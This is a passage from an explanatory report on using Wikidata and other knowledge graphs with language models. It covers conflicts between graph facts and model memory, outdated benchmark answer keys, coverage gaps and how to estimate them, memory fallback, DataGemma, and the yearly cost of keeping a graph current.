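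Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, put this argument into mathematical form. A correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −1, and declining to answer 0. Let π be the share of questions for which the graph's answer is right. If a method always handles conflicts in the same way, its average score is:

score = π × (score when the graph is right) + (1 − π) × (score when the graph is wrong)

On a chart this is a straight line. The line is steep for a method that relies on the knowledge graph, which scores high when the graph is usually right and very low when it is usually wrong. It is flatter for a method that relies on memory. Someone who knew π could pick the better method for that value, and so would always do at least as well as any single method. This assumes that only π differs from one use to another.

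The researchers used a test called GRACE, which takes questions from an existing set and supplies the relevant part of Wikidata for each. They tested each question with four versions of the graph. In the first, the supplied facts are correct. In the second, a fact needed for the answer is missing. In the third, that fact is wrong, and in the fourth, the correct and wrong facts appear together. The model and the question stay the same, so any difference in the score comes from the graph.

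The next table uses their results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on a scale from −100 to 100. The first method is an ordinary prompt, with which the model in practice mostly follows the graph. The second, Astute RAG, relies more on the model's memory. The last column shows results for the researchers' own system, with π set to the true share.

| Share of graph answers that are right | Ordinary prompt | Astute RAG | Pham and Tran's system |
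|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −50.5 | −3.6 | 24.5 |
| 25% | −30.3 | 3.7 | 29.5 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 15.9 | 37.2 |
| 75% | 36.9 | 28.0 | 50.9 |
| 90% | 57.1 | 35.3 | 62.3 |

The ordinary prompt starts to outperform Astute RAG when the graph is right about 65% of the time. Relying on the graph is better than relying on the model's memory only above that point.

Instead of relying on a fixed rule for which source to trust, a method called AdaCAD measures how strongly the two disagree. It compares the model's predictions with and without the supplied facts and pushes the answer further towards the facts when the difference is large. But the two Canadian cases involve the same two names, so the amount of disagreement could be identical even though the supplied facts are right in one case and the model's own answer is right in the other.

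GRACE confirms this. When the supplied fact was wrong, AdaCAD's average weight for Llama 3.1 8B was almost the same whether the model knew the right answer (0.375) or not (0.367). On questions that this model could answer from memory, a wrong fact in the graph led to a wrong answer 20% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 70% with AdaCAD. The model had mostly declined to answer with the ordinary prompt, and AdaCAD turned those refusals into wrong answers.

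### How "Don't Pick a Winner" weighs the two

The system needs an estimate of how reliable the graph is and separate evidence about what information the model contains, both of which a fixed rule lacks. It works in five steps.

1. **Read the graph.** The model answers the question in the ordinary way from the supplied facts.
2. **Write down what the model knows.** The model sees the question and the facts again and writes up to eight short notes. A note can confirm a fact, contradict it, add another, or link the question to the answer. The system repeats this six times and counts how often each note appears, on the theory that a model states what it knows every time and what it guesses only sometimes.
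3. **Rate the notes.** A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true and useful. The system then words the note to match, from "I am confident" down to "I am not sure, but possibly".
4. **Compare the sources.** The model receives the facts, the worded notes and its first answer. It states separately what the graph supports and what it knows itself, notes any conflict, and draws a conclusion.
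5. **Choose or decline.** A second trained component gives each possible answer a probability. It adjusts the answers that come from the graph according to π, and declines to answer if no probability is above 50%.

The adjustment in the last step uses odds, which are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. The component learned from data in which the graph was right 25% of the time, so its starting odds for the graph are 1 to 3. Suppose it gives the graph's answer a probability of 40%, which is too low to use. If the operator knows that the graph is right 75% of the time, the odds for the graph are 3 to 1, nine times higher. Multiplying the odds for this answer by nine raises them from 0.67 to 6, which is a probability of 86%.

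The gains are large when the supplied fact is wrong. On those questions, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score rose from −63.9 with an ordinary prompt to 17.9 with the new system. In one example, the graph named United Parcel Service as the owner of the maker of Barbie. The model repeated this with the ordinary prompt, but with the new system it gave the graph's version and then corrected it to Mattel. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B improved less, from −19.1 to −4.1.

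Most of the benefit comes from the notes. Without them, the Qwen model's overall score across all four versions of the graph drops from 45.3 to 23.6, about the same as with the ordinary prompt. The full method takes roughly a dozen calls to the model for each question, and 5.2 seconds instead of 0.07.

### Old memories against a current graph

Pham and Tran's system is weak on the type of fact that most needs a maintained graph. They looked separately at 56 questions about organisations, covering facts such as owners, chief executives and heads of government. With the Qwen model and a correct graph, the system scored 16 points lower on these questions than the ordinary prompt did. It sometimes used an answer from the model's memory instead of the newer fact in the graph. With so few questions, the loss could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 32 points.

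The design makes this error hard to avoid. Generating the notes six times can expose a guess, but a model that firmly learned "Trudeau" will produce "Trudeau" all six times. The network that rates the notes also has no information about the model's training cutoff or the graph's age. Raising π increases the probability of the graph's answer without lowering that of the learned one, so an old answer can still outrank the graph's if the model gives it a high enough probability.

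Pham and Tran recommend setting π to 0.9 or higher where the supplied source is normally newer than the model. This setting protects current facts but gives up most of the protection against wrong ones. At π = 0.99, the Qwen system's score with a wrong fact was −63.7, almost identical to the ordinary prompt's. For facts such as who holds an office or runs a company, the operator is therefore close to having a fixed rule again.

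That may be acceptable if the graph is kept reasonably fresh. In the earlier example of an office that changes hands every four years, the copy was wrong only about 3.5% of the time. When π was between 90% and 99%, the new system beat the best simpler method by only 1.5 to 3.5 points with the Qwen model, a difference that could be due to chance. Elaborate weighing helps most when the graph is often wrong, and better upkeep reduces the need for it.

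Results outside GRACE were mixed. One test used 10,942 questions with web documents, 89% of which had been altered to contain an error. The Qwen system scored 31 points higher than the ordinary prompt but tied with Astute RAG. The Llama system scored 11 points higher than the ordinary prompt but 20 points lower than a method that doesn't use the documents. On housing law, where the Qwen model's own answers were wrong 60% of the time, adding the model's memory lowered the score from 11.4 to 2.0.

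### Wrong facts are not the same as outdated facts

Of these tests, only GRACE gives the model statements from a graph, and its wrong facts are artificial. The software replaced the correct answer with another entity, which was George Washington in 15% of the wrong versions. A model can often reject George Washington as the child of a Nigerian musician. An outdated fact is harder to detect because it was once true, fits the question and probably appears many times in the training data.

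The model's memory may contain the same outdated value. If a model trained in 2024 reads a graph copy from 2024, both give Trudeau, so there is no conflict to detect. The large gains on GRACE therefore don't show how well the system would handle a neglected Wikidata entry. A suitable test would use real old copies of Wikidata and models with different training cutoffs, and record whether the copy or the model was newer for each question.

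*HoH* and *FRESCO* use real changes, but the models read passages of text. A passage about a new coach may also mention the old one, while a graph can distinguish them with end dates and ranks. That should make a well-kept graph easier to use than text, but a wrong value from a graph lacks the surrounding sentences that could raise doubts.

### The test answers go out of date too

Researchers judge these systems against answer keys, which go out of date just as graphs do. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked by hand more than 1,000 questions from 16 datasets used to test question answering over graphs. They report that 57% of the answers were correct on average, although their figures for the individual datasets average closer to 56%. In the two most popular, WebQSP and CWQ, 52% and 49% of the answers were correct. About 30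 papers between 2023 and 2025 relied on one or both.

One question in the WebQSP dataset asks who is president of Peru now, and the answer key lists Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. Zhang and colleagues report that another dataset still lists Karl Lagerfeld as the creative director of Chanel, although he died in 2019. Many of these datasets depend on Freebase, which closed in 2016, so their answers can't reflect later changes.

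The 43% includes outdated answers, answers that were never right and lists that left out correct names, and the researchers give no separate share for each. The samples were small, with 60 questions for most sets. For LC-QuAD, the source of GRACE's questions, they judged only 38% of the sample correct. That error rate doesn't apply directly to GRACE, which includes only questions that passed its own checks against Wikidata, but those checks can't find a value that is outdated in Wikidata itself.

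Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured ageing on its own in five general tests of factual accuracy. They selected the questions whose answers can change, searched the web for current answers, and compared them with the answer keys as of July 2025.

| Test | Released | Time-sensitive answers that no longer matched |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% |
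| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% |

These figures cover only the time-sensitive questions in each test. They are probably too high, because the search made mistakes. In a manual check, about 10% of its answers did not match the evidence it had found. The BoolQ figure is especially doubtful. Its questions have yes-or-no answers, so a search that guessed at random would disagree with the answer key about half the time, and almost two-thirds of the facts are unlikely to have reversed in six years.

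An outdated answer key penalises models for being up to date. For example, the key for SelfAware gives China as the most populous country, so a model that answers India loses a mark. Across the eight models and five tests, Jiang and colleagues found that this happened on 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions. A system with an updated graph could therefore score lower than one with an old copy, and a developer who trusted the score would choose the outdated one. Experiments like *HoH*'s avoid this problem if they supply both the passages and the date on which the question is meant to be asked.

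### Outdated answers in real products

Outdated answers also reach the public. In 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for their study *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 media organisations in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. In one case, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death.

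The 20% includes invented details as well as outdated information, so it is not a rate of outdated answers. The study also can't show where those answers came from, because the journalists judged the finished text without a full record of what each assistant had retrieved. The wrong pope could have come from the model's training, an old web page, a search index that nobody had refreshed, or an outdated entry in a graph. To tell these apart, a developer would need to log each value the model received, with its source and the date of the copy.

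## What is missing from Wikidata, and how do gaps affect answers?

A coverage gap is a true fact, or a whole entity, that the graph does not contain. Checking a log of retrieved values can expose outdated facts, but the log won't include facts that nobody entered. When a system encounters a gap, it has to decline to answer, work out the answer from other statements, or fall back on what the model learned in training. It may also fail to notice the gap, because a list of three names looks the same whether it is complete or missing two.

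### Four kinds of gap

The most basic gap is a missing entity. If Wikidata has no item for a village, a system can't look up anything about it because there is no identifier to put in the query. A system can also miss items that do exist if it relies on a search index that leaves them out. Wikidata's vector database, for example, covers only about 30 million of Wikidata's items.

In other cases the item exists but a statement is missing. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) found several such gaps when they moved a set of real search questions from Freebase to Wikidata for *Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less*. Wikidata had no residence for the American revolutionary Patrick Henry, so their reference query for "where did Patrick Henry live?" used his place of birth instead. Wikidata also had no data on countries' trade partners, so they dropped all the questions on that subject.

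A missing qualifier is harder to notice than a missing statement, because the statement it belongs to is still there. Without start and end times, even a complete list of a club's coaches doesn't show who was in charge in 2014.

The last kind of gap is a missing label, where the item has no name in the user's language or doesn't list the wording the user chose. When asked where "the allied invasion of France" took place, Xu and colleagues' system picked out the right phrase but found no Wikidata item under that name. The graph may already contain all the facts, and adding one label or alternative name would make them reachable.

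### Where the gaps are

Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues (2025), in *Filling in the Blanks?*, reviewed 45 papers that measured gaps in Wikidata. They sorted the gaps by subject (gender, race, wealth and development, occupation, geography and recency) and by whether an item is missing or exists but is poor in quality, inaccurate or incomplete. The table gives the main measurements and findings that complicate them.

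| Subject | Measured gap | Finding that points the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women are the subject of less than 22% of items about people | Existing items on women and men are of similar quality |
| Occupation | White people are 37% of the people in Wikidata but 84% of the scientists and 71% of the engineers | The mix of occupations is broadly like that of the United States |
| Geography | Western artists have about four times as many statements as non-Western artists, and Western artworks nine times as many | A study of American influence found it in articles on Western cultures but not in others |
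| Language | Eleven languages account for half of the content, and most have almost none | The names of properties and classes are much more evenly spread |
| Recency | Recent people get more coverage | The bias is weaker than in other graphs based on Wikipedia |

The review gives the 22% as a share of all Wikidata items, but the figure only makes sense as a share of items about people, because most items describe other things. The underlying studies mostly treat gender as male or female, so they can't show how well Wikidata covers anyone else. Only one of the 45 papers found a recency bias in Wikidata itself.

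Most of these figures compare groups within Wikidata and don't count missing facts. If a country has elected few women to the European Parliament, a complete list of its members will contain few women, and an answer based on that list will be right. Ripoll and colleagues therefore separate gaps that Wikidata's editors create from those that reflect society or the available sources. They attribute the gender gap mainly to society or the sources. They attribute the gap between Western and non-Western artists to Wikidata itself, because it does not match the number or importance of the artists.

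The figures on artists are probably more worrying for an AI system. If non-Western artists have a quarter as many statements, the system is more likely to find no answer to a question about one of them, even though the artist has an item. Despite the 22% figure, it could still answer every question about a particular woman correctly.

### Estimating coverage without the full truth

Coverage is the share of true facts that a knowledge graph contains. In the earlier example graph, Marie Curie had Polish citizenship but not Russian or French, so the coverage of her citizenships was one in three. We can calculate this only because we know all of her citizenships. For most of Wikidata, nobody has a complete list of the true facts, so researchers have to estimate how many there are.

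One method uses the partial completeness assumption: if the graph has at least one value for a property of an entity, it has all of them. *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that software uses this assumption to judge rules it finds in a graph. For example, the rule that spouses live in the same city might predict a city for 100 people. The graph might agree for 40, list only a different city for 10, and have no city for the other 50.

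- Counting the blanks as errors, the rule is right 40 times out of 100, or 40%.
- Under the partial completeness assumption the blanks don't count, so it is right 40 times out of 50, or 80%.

If the rule works equally well for the 50 people without a city, then 40 of its predictions for them are true facts that the graph lacks. The graph would then hold 40 of the 80 true facts the rule predicts, a coverage of 50%.

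The assumption is reasonable for a date of birth, which has one value, but poor for properties with several, such as Curie's citizenships, which it would treat as complete. Shrinivasan and Razniewski's existing-list test relied on the same idea and failed for this reason. People without a recorded city may also be more obscure than the rest, and the rule may work less well for them.

Another method compares an item with similar ones. Suppose at least eight in ten members of a parliament have a date of birth, a place of birth, a party, a constituency and an education in Wikidata. If the item for another member has four of these five properties, its estimated coverage is 80%. The method is easy for editors to understand and tells them which property to add, but it can't find a gap that the whole group shares, such as education if nobody had entered it for any member. Ripoll and colleagues warn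 that a poor choice of comparison, especially with popular items, can entrench the gaps those items already have.

Wikidata's own standards are uneven in the same way. Some communities of editors have written schemas, which set out what an item of a certain type should contain. At the time of the review, schemas existed for Swedish footballers and Chilean women's footballers, but not for footballers from anywhere else. Wikidata also has constraints that require an item with one property to have another. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an item with an occupation must also have an "instance of" statement, which records what kind of thing it is. Each violation identifies a missing statement, but Ripoll and colleagues note that there are too many violations for this method to be practical at scale.

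Neither method can count entities that are missing altogether. For those, researchers can borrow from ecologists, who estimate how many species live in a forest without finding them all. If many of the species in a sample turned up only once, there are probably many more that nobody has seen. A standard formula from the statistician Anne Chao is:

estimated total = number seen + (number seen once)² ÷ (2 × number seen twice)

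In a knowledge graph, an edit that mentions an item can count as a sighting. Suppose a sample of edits mentions 80 volcanoes, 20 of them once and 10 twice. The estimated total is 80 + 20² ÷ (2 × 10) = 100, so the estimated coverage is 80%.

The formula gives a minimum for the total, because some volcanoes may be so obscure that they have almost no chance of a sighting. It also depends on people making edits independently, but software imports much of Wikidata in bulk. If a bot adds 100 more volcanoes with one edit each, the number seen rises to 180 and the number seen once rises to 120. The estimated total then rises to 900 and estimated coverage falls to 20%, even though the graph is more complete.

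Edit counts alone are even harder to interpret. Ripoll and colleagues found one study that took a lack of recent edits as a sign that an item was complete, but they point out that it could equally mean editors had neglected the item.

### Deleting statements and asking again

Researchers measure how much gaps harm answers, which coverage estimates don't show, by deleting statements from a graph and asking the same questions before and after. *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an early experiment of this type, tested three systems that answer from a graph. In one version the researchers deleted a random 20% of statements. In another they cut one link in a shortest path from the entity in the question to the answer. The table shows accuracy on WebQSP, whose questions depend on Freebase.

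| System | Full graph | 20% of statements deleted | One link cut | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 76.8% | 72.2% | 65.4% | 50.5% |
| G-Retriever | 53.4% | 50.9% | 49.4% | 29.7% |
| ToG | 44.2% | 41.6% | 38.3% | 34.6% |

An incomplete graph was still much more useful than none. Removing a fifth of all statements lowered scores by only 2.5 to 4.6 percentage points, presumably because most of them were irrelevant to the question. Removing a single relevant link lowered scores by 4 to 11 points. Because WebQSP's answer key has so many errors, the drops within each row are more informative than the scores.

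Some of the lost answers could still be inferred from the remaining facts. After the researchers deleted the statement that Justin Bieber's nationality is Canadian, the graph still recorded that he was born in London, Ontario, and that London is in Canada. Asked for his country of birth, RoG answered "London" and G-Retriever "Ontario". In other cases, the deletion may have left no way to find the answer, so the drop in accuracy may reflect both failures of reasoning and questions that had become unanswerable.

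### When the answer has to be inferred

*What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* fixes this problem by deleting only statements that can be inferred from the rest of the graph. Zhou and colleagues used the program AMIE3 to find rules in the graph, such as "if X has parent Z, and Z has child Y, then X and Y are siblings". For each rule, they selected up to 30 cases where the graph contained both the conclusion and all the facts leading to it. They deleted the conclusion, kept the supporting facts, and had GPT-4 write a question about the deleted statement.

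The test uses three graphs with some statements deleted: a small artificial one of family relations, an extract from Freebase called FB15k-237, and an extract from Wikidata with about 20.5 million statements. The Wikidata extract lost only about 32,000 statements (0.16%), but each deletion removed the direct answer to a question. The test has over 42,000 questions.

Of the six main systems, RoG, G-Retriever and GNN-RAG were trained on each graph, while PoG, ToG and StructGPT used GPT-3.5-turbo to explore the graph step by step without that training. On a score that accepts partial matches, RoG fell from 70% with the complete graph to 63% with the incomplete one, and PoG fell from 58% to 45%.

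These scores understate the problem because many questions have several right answers. A system asked for someone's brothers gets credit for naming one whose statement is still in the graph. Zhou and colleagues therefore also measured how often successful responses included the specific answer whose statement they had deleted. This rate fell sharply for all the systems, though less for the trained ones.

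They published exact figures for a seventh system, Generate-on-Graph (GoG), designed for incomplete graphs. The last two columns below combine two of these figures to give the share of all questions on which GoG found the deleted answer.

| Graph | Any right answer, complete graph | Any right answer, incomplete graph | Deleted answer, complete graph | Deleted answer, incomplete graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
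| Family | 60% | 58% | 58% | 16% |
| FB15k-237 | 46% | 20% | 26% | 5% |

On the family graph, GoG seems almost unaffected by deletions if an answer needs only one right name to count as correct. But it found the deleted relative on only 16% of questions, down from 58% before the deletion. A user who asked for a full list would get a shorter one with no sign that anything was missing.

GoG deals with a gap by asking the model to write the missing statement from memory. The model couldn't do that here because the researchers had replaced the names of people and things with numbers, so that it would have to reason from the graph. When they gave the six main systems ordinary names for FB15k-237, the scores rose considerably. So in everyday use, a model's memory probably hides many gaps about famous people. It will help less with obscure people, and the graph is also likely to have less about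 them.

Models can usually make the missing inference once they have the evidence. When the researchers supplied the supporting facts and the rule, GPT-3.5-turbo answered 84% to 88% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 90% to 94%. About seven in ten of the systems' errors occurred because they did not retrieve those facts. In the rest, the system had the evidence but still got the answer wrong. Asked who the actor Ian Holm's spouse was, one system retrieved a statement naming Penelope Wilton but answered "Marriage", a word from unrelated statements about other actors.

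Some of the expected inferences are only good guesses. AMIE3 could keep a rule that held in as few as 30% of cases, or 40% under the partial completeness assumption. For example, the expected answer to a question about which series the Nokia Lumia 610 phone belongs to relies on inferring that it belongs to the same series as its successor. This is correct, but a cautious system might reasonably decline to answer.

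The models are also old, and stronger ones should reason better. *Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting* (2026) reran ToG with the much newer GPT-5.2. ToG still put a correct answer first on only about 59% of questions in two tests with incomplete graphs. There is no matching score for a complete graph, so some of those errors may not come from the gaps.

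Better search helps too. *GR-Agent*, a later system, gives the model tools for exploring the graph and a memory for promising paths. It beats other untrained systems and performs about as well as trained ones. The system in *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) tries to recover missing links from evidence elsewhere in the graph. It improved accuracy with six language models, on Wikidata as well as Freebase, and its advantage grew as the graph became sparser. Most of its remaining errors again came from failures to retrieve the right evidence.

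A recovered link may be correct but have no source that anyone can check, a problem that *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls a provenance gap. If a system saved such links to the graph as ordinary facts, coverage would look better, but later users could not tell recorded facts from inferred ones.

### Which missing facts matter most

The earlier deletion experiment showed that losing a single relevant link can matter more than losing a fifth of the graph. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at where the missing statement lies. They used 1,050 questions, each with a small set of supporting statements, and removed up to 30% of those statements in four ways: at random, by type of relation, near the entity in the question, or near the answer.

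Removing statements near the answer hurt the model's answers most. Removing background statements about the entity in the question often made no difference and sometimes improved the answer, probably because the model had less irrelevant material to process. For a question about who runs a company, the statement naming the chief executive is essential, but statements about its logo and stock exchange may only be a distraction.

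The number of statements in an item is therefore a poor guide to how useful it is. An item with ten statements can be more useful than one with 200 if only the smaller item contains the fact people ask about.

### Falling back on the model's memory

When a query returns nothing, many systems let the language model answer from memory. Xu and colleagues built an early system of this kind with Wikidata and GPT-3. A small model, WikiSP, turned the question into a SPARQL query, which the system ran on Wikidata. If the query returned nothing, the system asked GPT-3 and began the answer with "GPT-3 guesses that".

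The table shows their results on 454 questions.

| Outcome | GPT-3 alone | Wikidata first, then GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer from Wikidata | not used | 75.6% |
| Correct answer from GPT-3 | 66.4% | 15.2% |
| Incomplete answer from GPT-3 | 26.5% | 5.5% |
| Wrong answer from GPT-3 | 7.1% | 3.7% |

Combining Wikidata with GPT-3 raised the share of fully correct answers from 66% to 91% and halved the share of wrong ones. On a harder set of 50 questions, the combination answered 72% correctly (38% from Wikidata and 34% from GPT-3), compared with 62% for GPT-3 alone.

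The 91% depends on users catching some of the errors. The 24.4% of questions that went to GPT-3 in this calculation include all those that WikiSP got wrong, even if its query returned an answer. In one example, a user asks where the film *A Bronx Tale* takes place and WikiSP looks up where it was filmed. Because the result isn't empty, the fallback doesn't start automatically, and the user sees GPT-3's guess only after noticing the mistake and rejecting the answer. A user who didn't notice would be left with a wrong answer that appeared to come from Wikidata.

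The test also contained few coverage gaps. Xu and colleagues dropped 9% of the original questions, some because Wikidata lacked the data. For each remaining question, they wrote a reference query that could find the answer. The fallback mostly made up for faulty queries, so the results provide little evidence of how well a model's memory fills gaps in the graph.

The design also handles partial lists poorly. If the graph has only one of Marie Curie's three citizenships, the query succeeds and the system never consults the model, even if the model could supply all three. A safer design would also use the fallback for lists that are likely to be incomplete, although it would then need a way to choose which of the model's extra entries to accept.

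Users need to know whether an answer came from Wikidata or GPT-3, because the two are not equally reliable. GPT-3 answered 7% of all the questions wrongly, but on the questions Wikidata did not answer correctly, 15% of its answers were wrong and another 23% were incomplete. Those questions were evidently harder, so a user who judged GPT-3's answers to them by its overall accuracy would trust them too much.

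Answers from Wikidata and answers from the model's memory also go out of date differently. If a query for a newly created ministry returns nothing and the system answers from memory, it may name the head of the ministry that the new one replaced. A label such as "not found in Wikidata; answered from the model's training" would prompt the user to check the answer and help an editor see where a statement may be missing.

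### DataGemma and Data Commons

Data Commons, a Google project, combines public statistics from sources such as the United Nations and national census offices in one knowledge graph. In September 2024 it held more than 250 billion data points. That month Google released DataGemma, a set of language models trained to use Data Commons. *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways for the models to use the graph and reports how often it had data matching the models' queries.

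In the first method, the model adds a short query next to each statistic in its answer, such as a request for the unemployment rate in California. Software sends the query to Data Commons and puts the official figure beside the model's own so the user can compare them. The official figure is a more informative label than the warning on GPT-3's guesses. The researchers tested a smaller and a larger model on 101 questions.

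| Measure | 7B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Queries sent to Data Commons | 793 | 407 |
| Queries that returned a statistic | 366 (46%) | 114 (28%) |
| Queries for which Data Commons lacked the data | 30% | 37% |
| Returned statistics that were correct | 58% | 59% |
| Model's own figures that were correct | 5% | 17% |

The paper's text reports that only 23% to 24% of queries got a response, which doesn't match the counts in its tables. Most queries failed on either figure, most often because data was missing. Less common reasons were misunderstood queries and questions unrelated to public statistics.

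Even when Data Commons returned a figure, it was wrong for the purpose about 40% of the time. The software that interprets queries often returned a related statistic because the graph lacked the right one. This can be worse than an empty result, since the user sees an official number with a source and has no reason to suspect a gap. Reviewers preferred answers with Data Commons figures to the ordinary model's answers in 62% of comparisons for the smaller model and 76% for the larger one. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest that people may simply like answers with statistics.

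The second method retrieves whole tables from Data Commons and gives them to Gemini 1.5 Pro along with the question. The model quoted figures from the tables correctly 99% of the time, compared with 39% for the few figures it gave without them. But it used figures from Data Commons in only 24 to 29 of the 101 answers. Missing data was the cause in about 40% of the other answers, and poor queries in another 30% to 40%. Of the conclusions the model drew from the figures, 6% to 20% were incorrect.

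Data Commons also has geographical gaps. It had more than 180,000 statistical variables for the United States, far fewer for other wealthy countries and fewer still for the rest of the world. Figures for individual states and districts were scarce outside the US. The researchers wrote most of the test questions themselves, and many of their published examples are about American places, so coverage could be lower for users elsewhere.

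In September 2025 Google released an MCP server for Data Commons, which lets any model that supports the protocol query its statistics without special training. This could reduce the errors that came from badly written queries, because a current model can check a result and retry the query if it doesn't fit, but it won't help when Data Commons lacks the statistic.

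## What does it cost to build and maintain a knowledge graph, and who pays?

Finding gaps and outdated facts in a knowledge graph takes people's time, and so does fixing them. Researchers have estimated the cost of building a knowledge graph, but they have studied the cost of keeping one current much less. That cost depends mostly on the cost of finding the facts that have changed.

### The price of one statement

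Heiko Paulheim, a computer scientist at the University of Mannheim, estimated the cost per statement of several knowledge graphs in *How Much is a Triple?* (2018). He divided the cost of creating each graph by the number of statements in it.

| Graph | Who or what made the statements | Total cost | Statements | Cost per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Paid staff | $120 million | 21 million | $5.71 |
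| Freebase | The public, plus imported data | $6.75 billion | 3 billion | $2.25 |
| DBpedia | Software that reads Wikipedia | $5.1 million | 400 million | 1.3 cents |

Only the Cyc figure is based on a known budget. It is probably too high for ordinary facts, such as a country's capital, because Cyc's staff did the harder work of writing general rules about the world in a logical language.

Nobody logged the hours that people put into Freebase, so Paulheim based his estimate on Wikipedia. He calculated the time per sentence from an estimate of the hours volunteers had spent on the English edition, and assumed that a Freebase statement takes as long. His cost of $2.25 per statement represents about 19 minutes of work at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

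Nineteen minutes seems long for entering one value, though short for settling a disputed one. It is certainly too long for the many statements that Freebase imported in bulk. The assumed wage, however, lowers the estimate, since the same 19 minutes would cost about $9.30 at $30 an hour. The $6.75 billion is therefore a rough value for donated work, and neither Metaweb nor Google spent that much on Freebase.

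Paulheim estimated that writing DBpedia's software would cost $5.1 million. The paper gives this as 1.85 cents per statement, but dividing by 400 million statements gives 1.3 cents. Both figures fall within his range of roughly 1 to 15 cents for automatically built graphs, so the slip doesn't affect his main finding that software creates statements far more cheaply than people do.

The low price doesn't include the work of Wikipedia's volunteers, who wrote the articles that DBpedia's software reads. If they had charged for the articles at the rate used for Freebase, DBpedia would look much more expensive. A company building a similar graph of its own suppliers would have to pay for the software and, unless it already had them, the documents.

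In *Great Innovative Idea* (Wright, 2018), a post on an American computing association's blog, Paulheim says he hopes many people will question his assumptions. His estimates cover the cost of adding a statement to the graph but not of checking it a year later, which is their most important limit for an AI developer. The hours spent on Wikipedia must include some updating of old sentences, but he doesn't separate out that work or convert it into a yearly cost.

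### From building costs to upkeep

Upkeep consists of two tasks. Somebody has to check whether statements are still true, and somebody has to correct the ones that are not. If N is the number of statements, k the number of checks per statement per year, a the cost of one check, λ the number of changes per statement per year, and b the cost of one correction, then:

yearly cost = N × (k × a + λ × b)

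Suppose a graph has 1.65 billion statements, 1% of which change each year. Suppose also that checking a statement and correcting one each cost $2.25, the same as creating a statement in Freebase.

- Correcting every change costs 1.65 billion × 0.01 × $2.25, or about $37 million a year.
- Checking every statement once costs 1.65 billion × $2.25, or about $3.7 billion.

An outdated fact costs $225 to find but $2.25 to correct, because a reviewer has to open about 100 statements to find one that has changed.

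These inputs are all assumptions. The statement count is meant to be on Wikidata's scale. It is much lower than the 16 billion triples given in BigDATAwire's *Scaling the Knowledge Graph Behind Wikipedia* (2025), because the query service breaks one Wikidata statement into several triples, with separate ones for details such as rank and qualifiers. It also stores item names in many languages as triples.

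The 1% is a guess at an average across facts that never change, such as birthplaces, and facts that often do, such as football clubs. At that rate there would be 16.5 million changes a year, or about 7% of all edits if editors kept up their pace of February 2021, when they made 20 million. That is at least compatible with Shrinivasan and Razniewski's finding that few edits follow a change in the world.

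The cost of a check is the weakest assumption, because some facts, such as who is president of France, take less than 19 minutes to confirm. At the same minimum wage, a one-minute check costs about 12 cents. The table shows how the total changes with cheaper or less frequent checks, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Checking schedule | Checking | Correcting | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
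| Every year, $2.25 per check | $3,713 million | $37 million | $3,750 million |
| Every ten years, $2.25 per check | $371 million | $37 million | $408 million |
| Every year, 12 cents per check | $198 million | $37 million | $235 million |
| Every year, 1 cent per check | $17 million | $37 million | $54 million |

Under the ten-year schedule, an outdated fact would wait five years on average for its check, which is too long for facts such as who holds an office. Even with one-minute checks, finding changes costs five times as much as correcting them. Correction costs more than checking only when a check costs less than 2.25 cents, which in practice would require software. The other way to save money is to check changeable facts often and stable ones rarely.

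The formula omits the cost of adding missing facts and running servers. It also assumes that every check gives the right result. A reviewer who relies on an old web page may confirm an outdated value, in which case the check costs money without improving the graph.

Nobody reviews all of Wikidata, so nobody spends the $3.7 billion a year that would cost. An editor who reads about a player's transfer can update the entry without first checking 99 entries that haven't changed. This works well for facts that make the news, because editors in effect learn of the changes for free. Changes to other facts still have to be searched for, and usually nobody pays for that. In the check of German Wikipedia, too, finding faults seemed to be a bigger obstacle than fixing them.

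### Volunteers and bots

More than 24,000 volunteers check, update and extend Wikidata, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of public-interest technology, lists 25,203 recent contributors for May 2025 and 2.35 billion edits since Wikidata began.

If 24,000 people shared the 1.65 billion statements in the example, each would have nearly 69,000 to check. At one minute per statement, that is about 1,150 hours a year, more than half of a full-time job. At 19 minutes, each year of upkeep would take each person over ten years of full-time work. Correcting the changes would be more realistic, since each person would have about 690 a year. Even at 19 minutes each, that is around four hours a week.

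Even German Wikipedia, with its many outdated articles, has far more volunteers for its size than Wikidata. About 37,000 people work on it in an average month, or one for every 81 articles, while Wikidata has one for every 5,000 items. A typical item is much smaller than an article and may contain nothing that can change, so the ratios don't measure the same workload. Still, with so few people per item, Wikidata's volunteers are unlikely to look at most items regularly.

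The work is also unevenly divided among editors. Tools such as QuickStatements, which accepts a whole spreadsheet of statements at once, have accounted for around 60% of human edits, although fewer than 5% of human editors used them. Wikidata therefore depends heavily on a small share of its editors, and if several of them left, whole subjects could go without updates.

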